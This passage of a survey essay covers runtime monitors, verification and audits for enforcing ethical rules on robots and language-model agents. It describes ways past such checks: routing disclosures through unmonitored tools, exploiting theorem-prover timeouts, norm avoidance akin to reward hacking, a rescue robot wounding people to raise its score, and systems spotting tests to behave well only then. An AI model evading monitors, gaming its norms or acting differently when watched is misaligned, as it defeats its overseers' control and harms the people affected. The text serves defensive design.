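An enforcer needs two qualities, which Ligatti and colleagues call soundness and transparency. It is sound if the runs it lets through always obey the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed it. A layer that blocks everything is sound but useless. The airline baggage gate did badly on transparency, since 40 of its 42 refusals were wrong. A layer's false alarm interrupts a customer's task, whereas an engineer who gets one from a static verifier can rewrite the program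 before release.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that observe a system's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad must never happen. Basin et al. (2012) restate his finding as two conditions. The sequence of actions must be enough to decide whether the run complies, and no initial part of a compliant run may contain a violation.

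The second condition is necessary because a monitor can check only what has happened so far. If a run complies only because of a later event, the system might stop before that event happens.

Two rules for a clinic's software agent show the difference. The first is "never disclose", written as a ban on sending messages after reading a patient's file. Schneider uses almost the same example, and his monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". Once the agent reads a file, the monitor switches to the second state and blocks any attempt to send a message. Nothing the agent does later could undo a violation, so the monitor can safely act as soon as the agent tries to send one.

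The other rule is "eventually report", which requires the agent to tell a doctor about every change it makes to a patient's record. An agent that has not yet reported a change can still do so, however long it has waited, so the monitor never reaches a point where the rule is definitely broken. In a similar example from Schneider, once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering, but it can't make the seller deliver.

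Stopping a run enforces prohibitions well but duties poorly, even when a deadline turns the duty into a safety property. If the agent must report to the doctor within ten steps, the monitor can stop it before it takes a tenth step without reporting. The agent then hasn't broken the rule, but the doctor still has no report. If the deadline is ten seconds, the monitor can't enforce it at all, because the time runs out even if the agent is stopped.

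A monitor can also enforce "never disclose" only in a narrow form. The clinic presumably wants to prevent outsiders from learning anything confidential. Suppose the agent answers routine questions about most patients, but replies "I can't discuss this" whenever a patient has HIV. The refusal reveals the diagnosis. To detect this, a monitor would need to know how the agent answers questions about other patients, which the trace of this conversation doesn't show. Schneider classes such rules as information-flow policies, which are not properties of single runs. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on all messages after reading a file, but this will block many harmless messages.

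Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor receives every relevant step and that the host can't tamper with the monitor. He warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the rule has to cover them all. For example, a gate on a language-model agent's email tool won't stop the agent from putting a patient's name in a calendar invitation. If the agent can write files, the engineer also has to keep the checker's rules and stored state where the agent can't change them.

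The theory implies that several monitors of this kind working together enforce all their rules at once, so an operator can add them one at a time without redesigning the earlier ones.

### Monitors that hold back or add actions

Ligatti and colleagues (2005) analysed a more powerful kind of monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress the host's actions and insert others. It can hold back a series of actions while the host continues as if they had succeeded. If the series turns out to comply, the monitor carries the actions out. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

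This makes some versions of "eventually report" enforceable. When the clinic's agent changes a record, the monitor keeps the change as a draft. Once the agent files its report, the monitor saves the change and sends the report. If the agent never files one, the record stays as it was, so no change goes unreported.

Edit automata can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties, provided that a program can check whether each finite run complies and that doing nothing complies. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings do, so during a compliant run the monitor keeps reaching points where it can release the actions it has held back. Every safety property belongs to this class, and so do some duties.

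Other duties fall outside it. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that must eventually release every resource it acquires. The same problem can arise with the patient records if the agent's work overlaps:

change 1, change 2, report 1, change 3, report 2, change 4, report 3, …

Each change eventually gets its report, but from the first change onwards at least one report is always outstanding. The monitor would therefore hold back everything forever. If the changes don't affect each other, an engineer could have the monitor save each one together with its own report. But this changes the order of the agent's actions, so someone first has to show that the order doesn't matter.

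A monitor also can't hold back every kind of action. Ligatti and colleagues mention an email that must be sent before anyone can reply, and actions whose effect depends on when they happen. A robot can't pretend to lift a patient either. The monitor may also be unable to insert an action because it lacks a secret key the action requires. If it has the necessary facts and access, it could file an overdue report itself, which is probably closest to what the clinic wants, but it would then be doing part of the agent's job and could make its own mistakes.

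### Why a trace of actions cannot settle intention

A condition on intention is not a property of the action trace, so it is neither a safety property nor a duty that an edit automaton can enforce. The two cars that hit the dog leave the same trace, so any rule about the trace must give both the same verdict.

Schneider's definitions allow the trace to contain a system's internal states as well as its actions. If the host writes its intentions into the trace, F3b becomes the ordinary safety property that no bad intention ever appears there. The gray-box requirement in effect calls for such a trace. But the monitor can then guarantee only that the host never recorded a bad intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord make the same point about a system that states its intentions in language, where the checker has to rely on the system's honesty.

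Two of the other conditions also need more than the trace, because they depend on events that didn't happen and so weren't recorded. The checker must work out what would have happened without the harm to apply F4, and what would have happened without the action to apply F2 as reconstructed for the trolley runs.

Schneider's limit does not strictly apply to a double-effect layer, which gets information about future or alternative runs by reasoning from Γ. Schneider deliberately excluded mechanisms with such information and left open how much more they can enforce. The layer's guarantee goes beyond a simple monitor's, but it depends on predictions that could be wrong.

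### When the theorem prover runs out of time

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that even ordinary first-order logic, which is simpler than theirs, is undecidable. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can solve it for every input. Stenseke gives the standard example, Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine for every other program whether that program will eventually stop.

In first-order logic, a systematic search will eventually find a proof of any formula that has one, but it may run forever on a formula that has none. There is no general way to tell whether a running search will succeed. A checker that has to answer before a robot moves therefore needs a time limit.

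What happens at the time limit matters a great deal for double effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do not discuss time limits, so the following analysis is based on the published conditions and assumes that a programmer treats a time-out as "no proof".

| Condition | The action passes if the prover | Result of a time-out |
|---|---|---|
| F1, not forbidden | Finds no proof | Passes |
| F2, enough net good | Finds a proof | Fails |
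| F3a, a good effect intended | Finds a proof | Fails |
| F3b, no bad effect intended | Finds no proof | Passes |
| F4, harm not a means | Finds a proof | Fails |

A time-out can therefore let forbidden actions and bad intentions pass. For example, a drug might be forbidden for a patient because of a long chain of facts about their illness, age and other medicines. If the prover needs eight seconds to derive the prohibition and the limit is five, the action passes F1. With a limit of ten seconds, the same checker would block it. An attacker could exploit this by making the situation more complicated. The other three conditions give some protection, because the prover still has to prove each of them in time.

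A safer checker would distinguish "no proof exists" from "time ran out", and would block the action or ask a person when time ran out. But it will then refuse harmless actions when the situation is complicated. If the engineer limits the description to a fixed number of objects and moments, the prover can in principle finish its search and establish that no proof exists.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord are "cautiously optimistic" because software verification routinely copes with the same difficulty. But when a software verifier runs out of time, engineers normally treat the program as unverified, whereas under F1 and F3b a timeout would clear the action. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also suggest a library of common proof patterns, which could help the prover find a proof sooner if one exists but would not help show that none does.

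Even a proof found in time may not be final. The logic is non-monotonic, which means that new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, unlike in ordinary logic. For example, the prover may conclude that a track is clear because nothing in Γ places a person there, then have to withdraw that conclusion when the next camera image shows someone there.

### Verifying the consequence engine

The checker is also a program and can contain mistakes. But it is usually much smaller than the host, so engineers have a better chance of proving properties of it.

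Dennis and colleagues model checked all possible runs of the robot's consequence engine. The original engine was a Python program that ran on real robots. Their model checker, AJPF, works on Java programs, so they wrote a new version in Java and placed it in the five-by-five grid. At each step, each of two simulated people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

They proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that both people always stayed safe, because the second person sometimes fell into the hole. A second tool, which calculates probabilities, showed that this happened with a probability of 71.9% and that the first person never fell in.

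They could prove the weaker statement that a person never fell into the hole if the robot believed that the person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them. This held for both people, even though the robot can't rescue two at once, because whenever both were in danger, the hole blocked its path to the second. The result depends on the layout of the grid and on the robot's first move to the far corner.

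Dennis and colleagues then tested the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions and four possible outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. Each action could have any combination of these outcomes, which makes 16 combinations per action and 16⁴, or 65,536, cases in all. In every case, the engine chose an action that put a human in the hole only if every other action did the same. It chose an action that put the robot in the hole only if every other action did the same or harmed a human.

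This is strong evidence that the engine follows its priorities, and unlike the grid result, it doesn't depend on a map. It doesn't cover a choice between endangering one person and endangering two, because "a human in the hole" could occur only once per action. It also doesn't show that the robot protects people well. In the grid, where the engine has the same priorities, the second person usually falls in because the engine looks only one move ahead.

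The proof also applies only to the Java program, not to the Python program that ran on the robots. Costantini warns that rewriting a system for a verifier is usually at least partly manual, with no guarantee that the new version matches the original. Here the two versions differed because Dennis and colleagues had replaced the weighted scores with a strict order of priority.

### ETHAN and the least bad plan

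*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes ETHAN, a decision-making program for unusual situations, such as an emergency on an uncrewed aircraft. A separate planner gives ETHAN several plans, each labelled with the ethical principles it would violate. The labels include the kind of collision a plan might cause and any breach of the rules of the air. ETHAN then ranks the plans using an order of priority among the principles, which depends on the context.

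The researchers used model checking to prove that ETHAN only chooses a plan that violates a principle if all other available plans are worse. This is a more useful guarantee than "never violates a principle", which no system could meet in an emergency where every option does some harm.

The theorem covers only the plans that the planner makes available. If the planner offers a landing on a road and a landing in a school playground, ETHAN can satisfy the theorem by choosing the road, even if the planner missed an empty field. ETHAN also relies on the planner's labels, so it may rank the road as harmless if the planner fails to label it as occupied. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield therefore describe the earlier form of the result as a proof that the agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical one.

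ETHAN's designers also assumed that the aircraft behaves ethically in normal operation because engineers have tested or verified its ordinary decisions separately. The proof therefore covers the choice among plans in an emergency, but not the decision that an emergency has begun.

### VeriGuard and verified rule code

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, apply static verification to the code that checks a language-model agent at runtime. A user writes a rule in plain English, such as a ban on emails to addresses outside the company. A language model turns it into a Python function that allows or denies an action, and also writes formal conditions for that function. In the usual notation,

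{C_pre} p {C_post}

means that if C_pre is true before function p runs, p will finish and C_post will then be true. For the email rule, C_post could require the answer "deny" whenever a recipient's address is outside the company.

VeriGuard checks the rule for ambiguities and can ask the user about them. It then runs automatically generated tests, and a static verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the language model receives the error and revises its work.

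Nagini can't determine whether the conditions express what the user meant. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the soundness of the verification depends on the user checking the conditions by hand. But VeriGuard can also run without a user, in which case it resolves ambiguities by choosing the most plausible reading, and nobody checks the conditions. Since a language model writes both the function and the conditions, it could build the same misunderstanding into both, and the proof would still succeed.

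The proof also assumes that the function's inputs are correct. At runtime, a language model fills them in from the agent's data. VeriGuard's instructions give an example in which an agent wants to email two people, one identified by an address and the other only by name. The expected output lists an address for both, so the model has to guess the second. If it guesses a company address but the agent's email program has a private one for that person, the function will check the guessed address and allow the message. The message would then leave the company without making the proof invalid.

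VeriGuard's test results are good, but they provide little evidence about the value of the proof. On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on tool-using agents, about half to two-thirds of attacks succeeded without a defence, depending on the model. None succeeded with VeriGuard, but Miculicich and colleagues got the same result by simply asking a language model whether each action broke the rules. Agents completed more of their legitimate tasks with VeriGuard than with that simpler check, for example 63.3% instead of 40.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate fell to zero before they added formal verification.

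Another benchmark forbids certain users from doing certain things on the web. With GPT-4o, VeriGuard caught 99.0% of the forbidden actions, and 91.3% of its refusals were correct. The "formal safety guarantees" in the paper's summary don't mean that VeriGuard catches every violation, because the proof covers only the step from the function's arguments to its verdict. Mistakes can still occur before the arguments reach the function or in the conditions themselves.

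The system also has to act on the verdict. In one set-up, VeriGuard only told the agent which rule it had violated and asked for a new plan, and 11.9% of attacks succeeded on average. With the same rule code, practically none succeeded when VeriGuard also blocked the suspicious tool call.

### Perception, the world model and the choice of rule

Dennis and Fisher propose an architecture that keeps these sources of error apart. Several "evidential reasoners" turn sensor data and predictions into statements, such as "this plan risks a collision", and an "ethical arbiter" decides what follows from them. Engineers can then verify the arbiter's logic separately from the accuracy of the evidence.

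The evidence is usually the weaker part. Dennis and Fisher found that the existing systems they surveyed either obtained it by very simple methods or were given it. Arkin's governor for military robots, for instance, relied on the assumption that the robot could identify targets accurately, and the case studies supplied the necessary information in advance. Even if an arbiter is proven correct, the system can still act wrongly when a camera misses a person.

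Predictions need their own tests for the same reason. The consequence engine's choice is only as reliable as its simulator's predictions, and Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulation could establish risks to a person's autonomy or to privacy within a family. An engineer can compare predicted and actual results on past runs, but this gives an error rate, not a proof.

Costantini explains that a learning agent can be difficult or impossible to verify fully, even by repeating the check each time it learns something. A proof about a separate, fixed checker remains valid when the host agent learns, because the checker's code hasn't changed. The engineer still has to confirm that the information from the host means the same as before.

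The proof does not cover the choice of rule. Dennis and Fisher distinguish between mistakes in programming a rule and mistakes in expressing our values as a rule, and model checking against the written rule finds only the first kind. Even a modest rule can be hard for people to review. For example, GenEth, a system for a care robot, divides the possible comparisons between two actions into 13 regions, each with its own combination of ethical considerations.

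The consequence engine's rule is simpler, perhaps too simple. It always ranks humans above the robot, so it can't let the robot move slightly too close to a person to avoid being destroyed, which Dennis, Fisher and Winfield think might be acceptable. It also can't treat the same outcome as worse in one context than in another. If the researchers had ranked the robot above humans and written the formulas to match, the model checker would have confirmed that ranking too.

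## Building the rule in, checking at runtime, or auditing afterwards

Suppose a taxi company wants its driverless cars to pass schools slowly. Its engineers can write this rule into the program that plans each trip, so that the program accounts for schools when it chooses the route and speed. They can also leave that program unchanged and add a separate check that blocks any command to go too fast near a school. Or they can record the trips and check the records for speeding each evening. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord discuss only the first two options, but the third needs little more than a good log.

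| | Building the rule in | Checking at runtime | Auditing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to intentions | Good if engineers write explicit goals, poor if the system learns its behaviour | Only what the host exposes at that moment | The same records, with time to compare runs |
| Retraining | New planning or new training for each rule | None | None |
| Independence of the check | Low, since the system applies the rule to itself | High if the checker has its own rules and data | High if somebody else keeps the log |
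| Changing the rule | Plan or train again, sometimes with new inputs | Edit the rule | Edit the rule, and apply it to old logs too |
| Lost performance | Depends on the rule, but the system can plan around it early | Tasks that fail after a late refusal, and a delay at each check | None during the task |
| Time of intervention | Before the system goes into use | Just before each action | After the action |

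Access to intentions matters most for double effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider it straightforward to build a logic-based system that complies with the doctrine, because its goals and obligations are formulas that a prover can read. They also say it is an open question whether a machine could learn such an intricate principle with existing methods. Training a norm into a neural network doesn't make the network's intentions easier to look up, so building the rule in makes intentions accessible only in some designs.

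### Planning under an ethical constraint

An obvious way to build in a norm is to change the reward, for example by subtracting points for speeding. The engineer then has to express travel time and danger to pedestrians in the same unit, and a small change in the points can change the behaviour a great deal. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), keep the two apart. They describe the task as a Markov decision process, which is like a POMDP except that the system always knows its current state. A policy π has a value V(π), the total reward it can expect. A moral principle ρ is either true or false of the whole policy. The system then has to solve:

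maximise V(π) over all policies π, subject to ρ(π)

To compute this, they use a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Its unknowns are the numbers μ(s, a), which represent how often the system can expect to take action a in state s, with later occasions counting for less. R(s, a) is the expected reward for that action, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that it leads to state s′, d(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and γ is the discount for later steps:

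maximise Σ(s, a) μ(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to μ(s, a) ≥ 0 and Σ(a′) μ(s′, a′) = d(s′) + γ Σ(s, a) T(s, a, s′) μ(s, a)

The second condition ensures that the system leaves each state as often as it starts or arrives there. The ethical rule is one more constraint on μ. Svegliato and colleagues wrote three versions, each a deliberately simplified form of an ethical theory:

- **Forbidden states, after divine command theory:** T(s, a, f) μ(s, a) = 0 for every forbidden state f, so the system never takes an action that has any chance of leading to f.
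- **Duties with penalties, after the theory of prima facie duties:** the expected total penalty for neglected duties must not exceed a tolerance τ.
- **Exemplars, after virtue ethics:** the system may take an action in a state only if a moral exemplar took the same action in that state.

These constraints are easy to compute but crude. If "pedestrian injured" is a forbidden state and the model gives every drive a tiny chance of injuring someone, the only permitted policy is to stay parked. With penalties, a 1% chance of a penalty of 300 counts the same as a certain penalty of 3. With exemplars, no action is permitted in a state that no exemplar visited. None of the three distinguishes harm used as a means from harm that is a side effect.

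### The price of compliance

Svegliato and colleagues tested ethical constraints on a simulated car that crosses a city on streets, county roads and highways. On each road, the car encounters light (80% probability) or heavy (20%) pedestrian traffic, then drives at the speed limit or 10 mph below or above it. They define the "price of morality" as the value the car loses compared with a car without ethical constraints. The reward reflects travel time, so this loss is roughly the extra time the trip takes.

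| Constraint | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: speeding | 14.6% | 15.3% | 20.1% |
| Forbidden: speeding, and normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.1% | 16.5% | 24.3% |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.9% | 7.2% | 18.9% |
| Exemplars who drive cautiously | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Exemplars who also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.9% | 94.4% | 30.3% |

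The unconstrained car drives 10 mph over the limit all the way, so the price in the first row reflects only obeying the speed limit, which a human driver has to do anyway. The ban on normal speed in heavy traffic and the cautious exemplars have the same price because they amount to the same rule here, although they stand for different ethical theories. The 94.4% comes from a rule that keeps the car off highways and away from a school and a college. The price of that rule is only 30.3% on trip 3, so an engineer has to measure the price on the trips the car will actually make.

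With the tolerance of 9, the car sometimes speeds on the first road if there are few pedestrians, and drives at normal speed there if there are many. It does this because an optimiser uses the available tolerance to save time. An engineer who meant the tolerance as a margin for bad luck might not expect this.

Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program a car that could break certain speed rules at most once per trip on average. Each expert did this once by changing the reward and once by writing a duty constraint. All the cars with a constraint met the requirement and were as fast as it allowed. Most of the cars with a changed reward were too slow or broke the rules too often. The constraint also took less time to write, 24 minutes on average instead of 45. The sample was small, however, and the task suited the duty constraint particularly well because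 a limit of "once on average" has the same form as the constraint's tolerance.

Svegliato and colleagues criticise ethical governors as "myopic" because they consider only the system's next action. A car that plans its whole trip can avoid the school from the start, whereas a governor may stop it only at the last corner. The criticism is plausible, but they did not run a governor on the same trips, so the figures in the table don't show how much time planning ahead saves.

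The constraint is fairly easy to change, because the engineer can edit it and solve the problem again without changing the description of the task. But the method needs a complete model with the probability of every result of every action, and nobody has one for a language-model agent that answers customers. Even a car's model leaves things out, and Svegliato and colleagues recommend telling the owner what is missing. If the rule accounts for pedestrians but not wildlife, for example, the manual should mention that.

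### Training an agent on a norm checker's verdicts

An agent that learns by trial doesn't need such a model. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* builds a norm into this kind of agent with the normative supervisor that otherwise filters Pac-Man's moves at runtime. During training, the theorem prover examines each move and gives the agent a second reward:

R_norm(s, a) = −1 if the prover shows that a is forbidden in s, and 0 otherwise

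The agent learns two estimates, Q_task for the game and Q_norm for the norm. It can combine them either in a weighted sum, Q_task + w · Q_norm, or by strict priority, choosing the move with the best Q_task from those with the best Q_norm.

The paper proves that the size of the penalty doesn't change which policies are best by the norm, because doubling the penalty doubles every value of Q_norm. This removes the need to choose a number only under strict priority. In the weighted sum, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling w, so the engineer still has to find a w that is large enough.

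The main experiment used a maze of 5 by 3 squares with one ghost. The norm required Pac-Man to be benevolent, and further rules specified that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person and that eating a person is not benevolent. A second experiment used the full-size maze with two ghosts. The agents played 1,000 test games in each condition. In the small maze, the weighted sum and strict priority gave identical results.

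| | Small maze: games won | Small maze: ghosts eaten | Large maze: games won | Large maze: ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.5% | 851 | 90.8% | 1,669 |
| Training with the norm | 82.0% | 142 | 91.9% | 34 |
| Ordinary training, with the runtime supervisor | 46.6% | 0 | 91.1% | 43 |
| Training with the norm, and the runtime supervisor | 86.3% | 1 | 90.4% | 21 |

In the small maze, each method alone had a weakness. The trained agent ate 142 ghosts. The proofs describe the best possible policy, which 9,000 training games evidently didn't produce. The supervised agent ate none, but it won fewer than half its games, probably because it had learned to hunt the ghost and the supervisor kept stopping it at the last moment. The paper compares this to a car that drives up to private land, learns only there that it may not enter, and has to turn back. The agent that used both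 methods ate one ghost and won more often than any other agent.

Results from the large maze support combining training with supervision less strongly. Late refusals did not hurt the supervised agent there, since it won about as often as the others. The paper describes training as more effective than supervision in this maze, but the difference between 34 and 43 ghosts could easily be chance. Using both still gave the lowest number of ghosts.

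Strict priority failed in the large maze. Pac-Man stayed in his starting position for the whole game because he could not break the norm there. Engineers can prevent this by accepting some risk of a violation, but then they again have to choose a weight.

### Changing a trained-in rule

The same experiments show how hard it can be to change a norm after training. In the large maze, a new norm permitted Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. The supervised agent then ate 831 blue ghosts in 1,000 games and no orange ones. The agent trained with the new norm ate 18 blue ghosts and 17 orange ones, so the permission had almost no effect. Its inputs included the number of ghosts nearby but not their colours, so it could not learn to treat them differently. Once it had separate inputs for each colour, it ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones.

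The penalty is also all or nothing. Suppose an agent ought to visit a sick neighbour, and ought to phone if it doesn't visit. As the method stands, phoning and doing nothing receive the same penalty because both count as failing to visit, so the penalty gives the agent no incentive to learn the second-best action.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, develops this kind of training further. Pinocchio stands for an agent that will do anything for a reward, and Jiminy Cricket for the advisers who judge it. The advisers represent stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement, who may disagree about whether a norm applies. A symbolic reasoning program weighs their arguments, including those for and against an exception, and the agent learns from the resulting judgement. Like GRACE, the approach combines explicit rules with learning.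 Alcaraz tested it in simulated taxi tasks and presents an algorithm that extracts the arguments automatically, because writing them by hand would be a lot of work.

Alcaraz also warns of "norm avoidance", a danger for any system that learns under norms with exceptions. It resembles reward hacking, in that the agent games the norms instead of following them as intended. For example, a taxi that may speed when a passenger is ill could learn to drive so roughly that passengers become ill. The exception would then really apply, so a runtime checker that looked only at the present situation would approve the speeding. The engineer therefore has to write the exception to exclude emergencies the taxi caused.

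### The case for proving compliance during construction

Training makes violations rarer but gives no proof of how the trained system will behave. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue that designers should build systems whose compliance follows from their construction. They start from Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide for every other program whether its behaviour has a certain property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Here, the property is that a judge J(i, o) accepts the system's output o for every input i.

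The proof assumes a verifier that always gives the right answer. A programmer could then write a program that runs this verifier on its own code, produces a forbidden output if the verifier judges it compliant, and produces only permitted outputs otherwise. The verifier would be wrong in both cases, so no verifier can always be right.

No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program complies with a rule, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular program does. Melo and colleagues therefore propose starting with a few components that have been proved compliant and combining them only through operations that preserve compliance. Every system built this way complies, so nobody has to check the finished system. They illustrate the principle with neural networks, where a network with a finite number of layers always finishes running because each layer needs a fixed amount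 of computation.

Finishing is unusually easy to preserve when programs are combined, though. If two payment programs each stay below a daily limit of €1,000, an agent that uses both can still spend €1,800 in a day. The engineer would need an operation that joins the programs under one shared limit, and Melo and colleagues do not offer such operations for ethical norms.

They also write that once a system is certain to finish, its other properties become decidable. This is true if the input's length is limited, because a program can then test every possible input, though doing so is rarely practical. A 125-character message, at eight bits per character, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with 302 digits. If the input's length is unlimited, the test never ends, even though the system finishes on every input.

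The paper's more practical proposal is to run the judge on each output and replace any output it rejects with a harmless one that it accepts. This works for any model that finishes running, and every output that leaves the system has passed the judge. The model itself is unchanged, so the method is essentially a runtime verification layer. The paper argues against imposing alignment on a model after it is built, but its most usable guarantee comes from doing so.

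Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a filter, or any other runtime monitor, because the filter checks individual actions rather than the whole program. Undecidability is therefore a weak argument against verification layers, except where the check itself requires a proof search that may not finish, as with the doctrine of double effect.

The guarantee is correspondingly narrow. An agent might send a thousand emails to the same person, each acceptable on its own. If J checks one email at a time, they all pass. Melo and colleagues warn that agents which run in a loop can lose the guarantee, because J covers only a single output of the model and the loop might never end. They recommend limiting the number of steps. That makes the agent stop, but the engineer still has to give J the history needed to detect harassment. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining J is the main difficulty in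 practice.

### How developers of language models combine the two

Melo and colleagues describe methods for training principles into a language model and for checking its outputs separately. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's preferences to train a reward model, which then scores the language model's answers during training. Constitutional AI needs less human labelling because the model criticises its own answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution, and learns to give answers that comply. Constitutional Classifiers are separate filters that detect potentially harmful outputs and block them while the model is in use.

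Melo and colleagues regard these classifiers as the closest existing counterpart to their filter. Unlike their filter, the classifiers learned what counts as harmful from examples, so nobody can prove that they recognise every harmful case. The trained-in principles have the same limitation because they depend on what the training data covered.

A developer has good reason to use both training and a runtime filter. Training affects every answer, including kinds of harm for which nobody has built a filter, while the developer can change the filter without retraining the main model. The filter adds less protection if it fails on the same cases as the training. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of dangerous requests, and a filter misses 5% of harmful answers in a general test. If these failures are independent, 0.05% of dangerous requests succeed. But if the odd phrasing that caused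 the model to fail also causes the filter to fail, the figure could be close to 1%. The developer should therefore test the filter on harmful answers that the trained model gave, not on a general collection.

### Testing a copy while the original works

Several researchers have proposed ways to stop an AI system that is behaving badly, including designs meant to keep a learning system from resisting its off switch. Arnold and Scheutz, in *The “big red button” is too late* (2018), object that such a switch comes into use only when the system has already gone wrong. The proposals also don't explain how anybody would detect a violation in time. Arnold and Scheutz would prefer designers to give systems explicit principles and verify how they will act. Because many systems won't allow that, they propose to test them continually instead:

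1. At random intervals, a program outside the system's reach adjusts a simulated world until it matches what the system's sensors are receiving.
2. The program copies the system and connects the copy to the simulation, while the original carries on with its work.
3. A scenario generator puts the copy in an ethically difficult situation for which it has a correct response on record.
4. If the copy passes, the program switches the copy off. If it fails, the program stops the original as well, and a small shutdown routine brings the machine into a safe state.

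One of their examples is a rescue robot whose performance is measured by how many wounded people it reports. It learns that it can improve its results by wounding healthy people. The robot's copy would attack a simulated person, and the program would stop the robot before it met a real person.

A gate avoids part of the objection to the off switch, because it checks an action before it happens and doesn't rely on a person to notice a problem. But it only blocks violations the host is about to commit, whereas a simulation can warn of what the host has learned to do in situations that haven't come up yet. A test once an hour can't replace the gate, though, because it does nothing about violations between tests.

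Rare misbehaviour takes many tests to catch. If a system misbehaves in 1% of scenarios and the scenarios are independent, the chance that 100 tests all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It takes 299 tests to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Arnold and Scheutz acknowledge that passing the tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and that the scenarios have to resemble what the system will face in use.

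The copy must also be unable to detect the test. Arnold and Scheutz cite Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. They hope to prevent this with realistic simulations, and argue that a system could not easily fake a pass because generating an ethical problem with its solution is much easier than solving one. But a system only has to recognise that it is being tested and then behave well, which may be easier than working out which principle is being tested. The earlier evidence that Claude often registered when it was being evaluated makes this a serious weakness for language models.

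Language models suit the proposal well in another respect. Copying a robot's state and surroundings is difficult, and Arnold and Scheutz offer only a sketch of their design. To copy a conversation, an operator just has to resend the transcript to the same model, with simulated tools in place of the real ones.

### What an audit can establish

An audit can check some things that a runtime gate can't. At the end of the day, the clinic agent's log shows whether a doctor received a report for every changed record. An auditor can also compare conversations, and might discover that the agent refuses to answer questions only when they concern patients with HIV. The auditor also has time to ask an expert or run a theorem prover overnight.

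Old logs are also useful for testing a new rule. For example, the replay study of recorded agent runs showed that its general rules about approval raised too many false alarms to serve as a gate.

An auditor's findings depend on what the log contains. A log without violations is reassuring only if it includes every relevant action and the system couldn't alter it. Even a complete log usually won't show what the system intended. In the Volkswagen case, an auditor with only the test results would have found nothing wrong, and would have needed measurements from ordinary driving to see that the cars performed differently there.

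Arnold and Scheutz mention a proposal for an "ethical black box" which, like a flight recorder, would record a robot's decisions so that people can explain them later. They object that it only covers decisions the robot has already made. This is true of any audit, but how much it matters depends on the harm. If a faulty agent pays out 100 wrong refunds of €50 a day, the company could lose up to €35,000 before a weekly audit catches the error, or €5,000 before a daily one does, and it may recover some of the money. If the agent sends a patient's diagnosis to the wrong person, even an hourly audit can't undo the disclosure.

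### A purchased language model and a planner under development

A clinic might buy access to a language model to book appointments and write to patients. The provider controls the model, so the clinic can build in a norm only by writing instructions, which the model may not follow. The provider's training may help, but the clinic can't verify how much. The clinic also can't read the model's intentions, so it can't do a real check for double effect.

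The clinic does control the software that carries out the tool calls, so it can add a check that lets the email tool send messages about a patient only to addresses in that patient's file. This replaces "never disclose confidential information" with a narrower rule that ordinary code can apply. Every other tool that can send information out needs the same check. Regular audits by people are better suited to norms about tone or treating patients equally, and a member of staff should review messages that could do serious harm before they are sent. The clinic should also run a set of simulated conversations before the agent starts work and again whenever the provider changes the model, since the change may affect the agent's behaviour even though the code for the checks stays the same.

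A company still developing a planner for a hospital robot is in a much better position. Its engineers are writing out the goal, the actions and their effects anyway, so they can mark the harmful effects at the same time. They can remove forbidden actions from the planner's list and have it look for plans that cause no avoidable harm, which prevents many late refusals. They can also use the explicit goal to test for intentions, and the planner's model to check whether a harm is a means to that goal. If the hospital later changes a rule, the robot needs new plans but no retraining.

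Relying on the planner alone would still be unwise. If the engineers forgot that cutting the power to a lock also cuts it to a ward, the planner would choose to cut the power, and a checker with the same list of effects would approve the plan. A separate gate with access to the hospital's electrical plan could catch the mistake before the power goes off. After each day's work, the engineers can compare the effects the planner predicted with those the building's sensors recorded. An unexpected power cut means an effect is missing from the model, and adding it will help more than writing a stricter rule.
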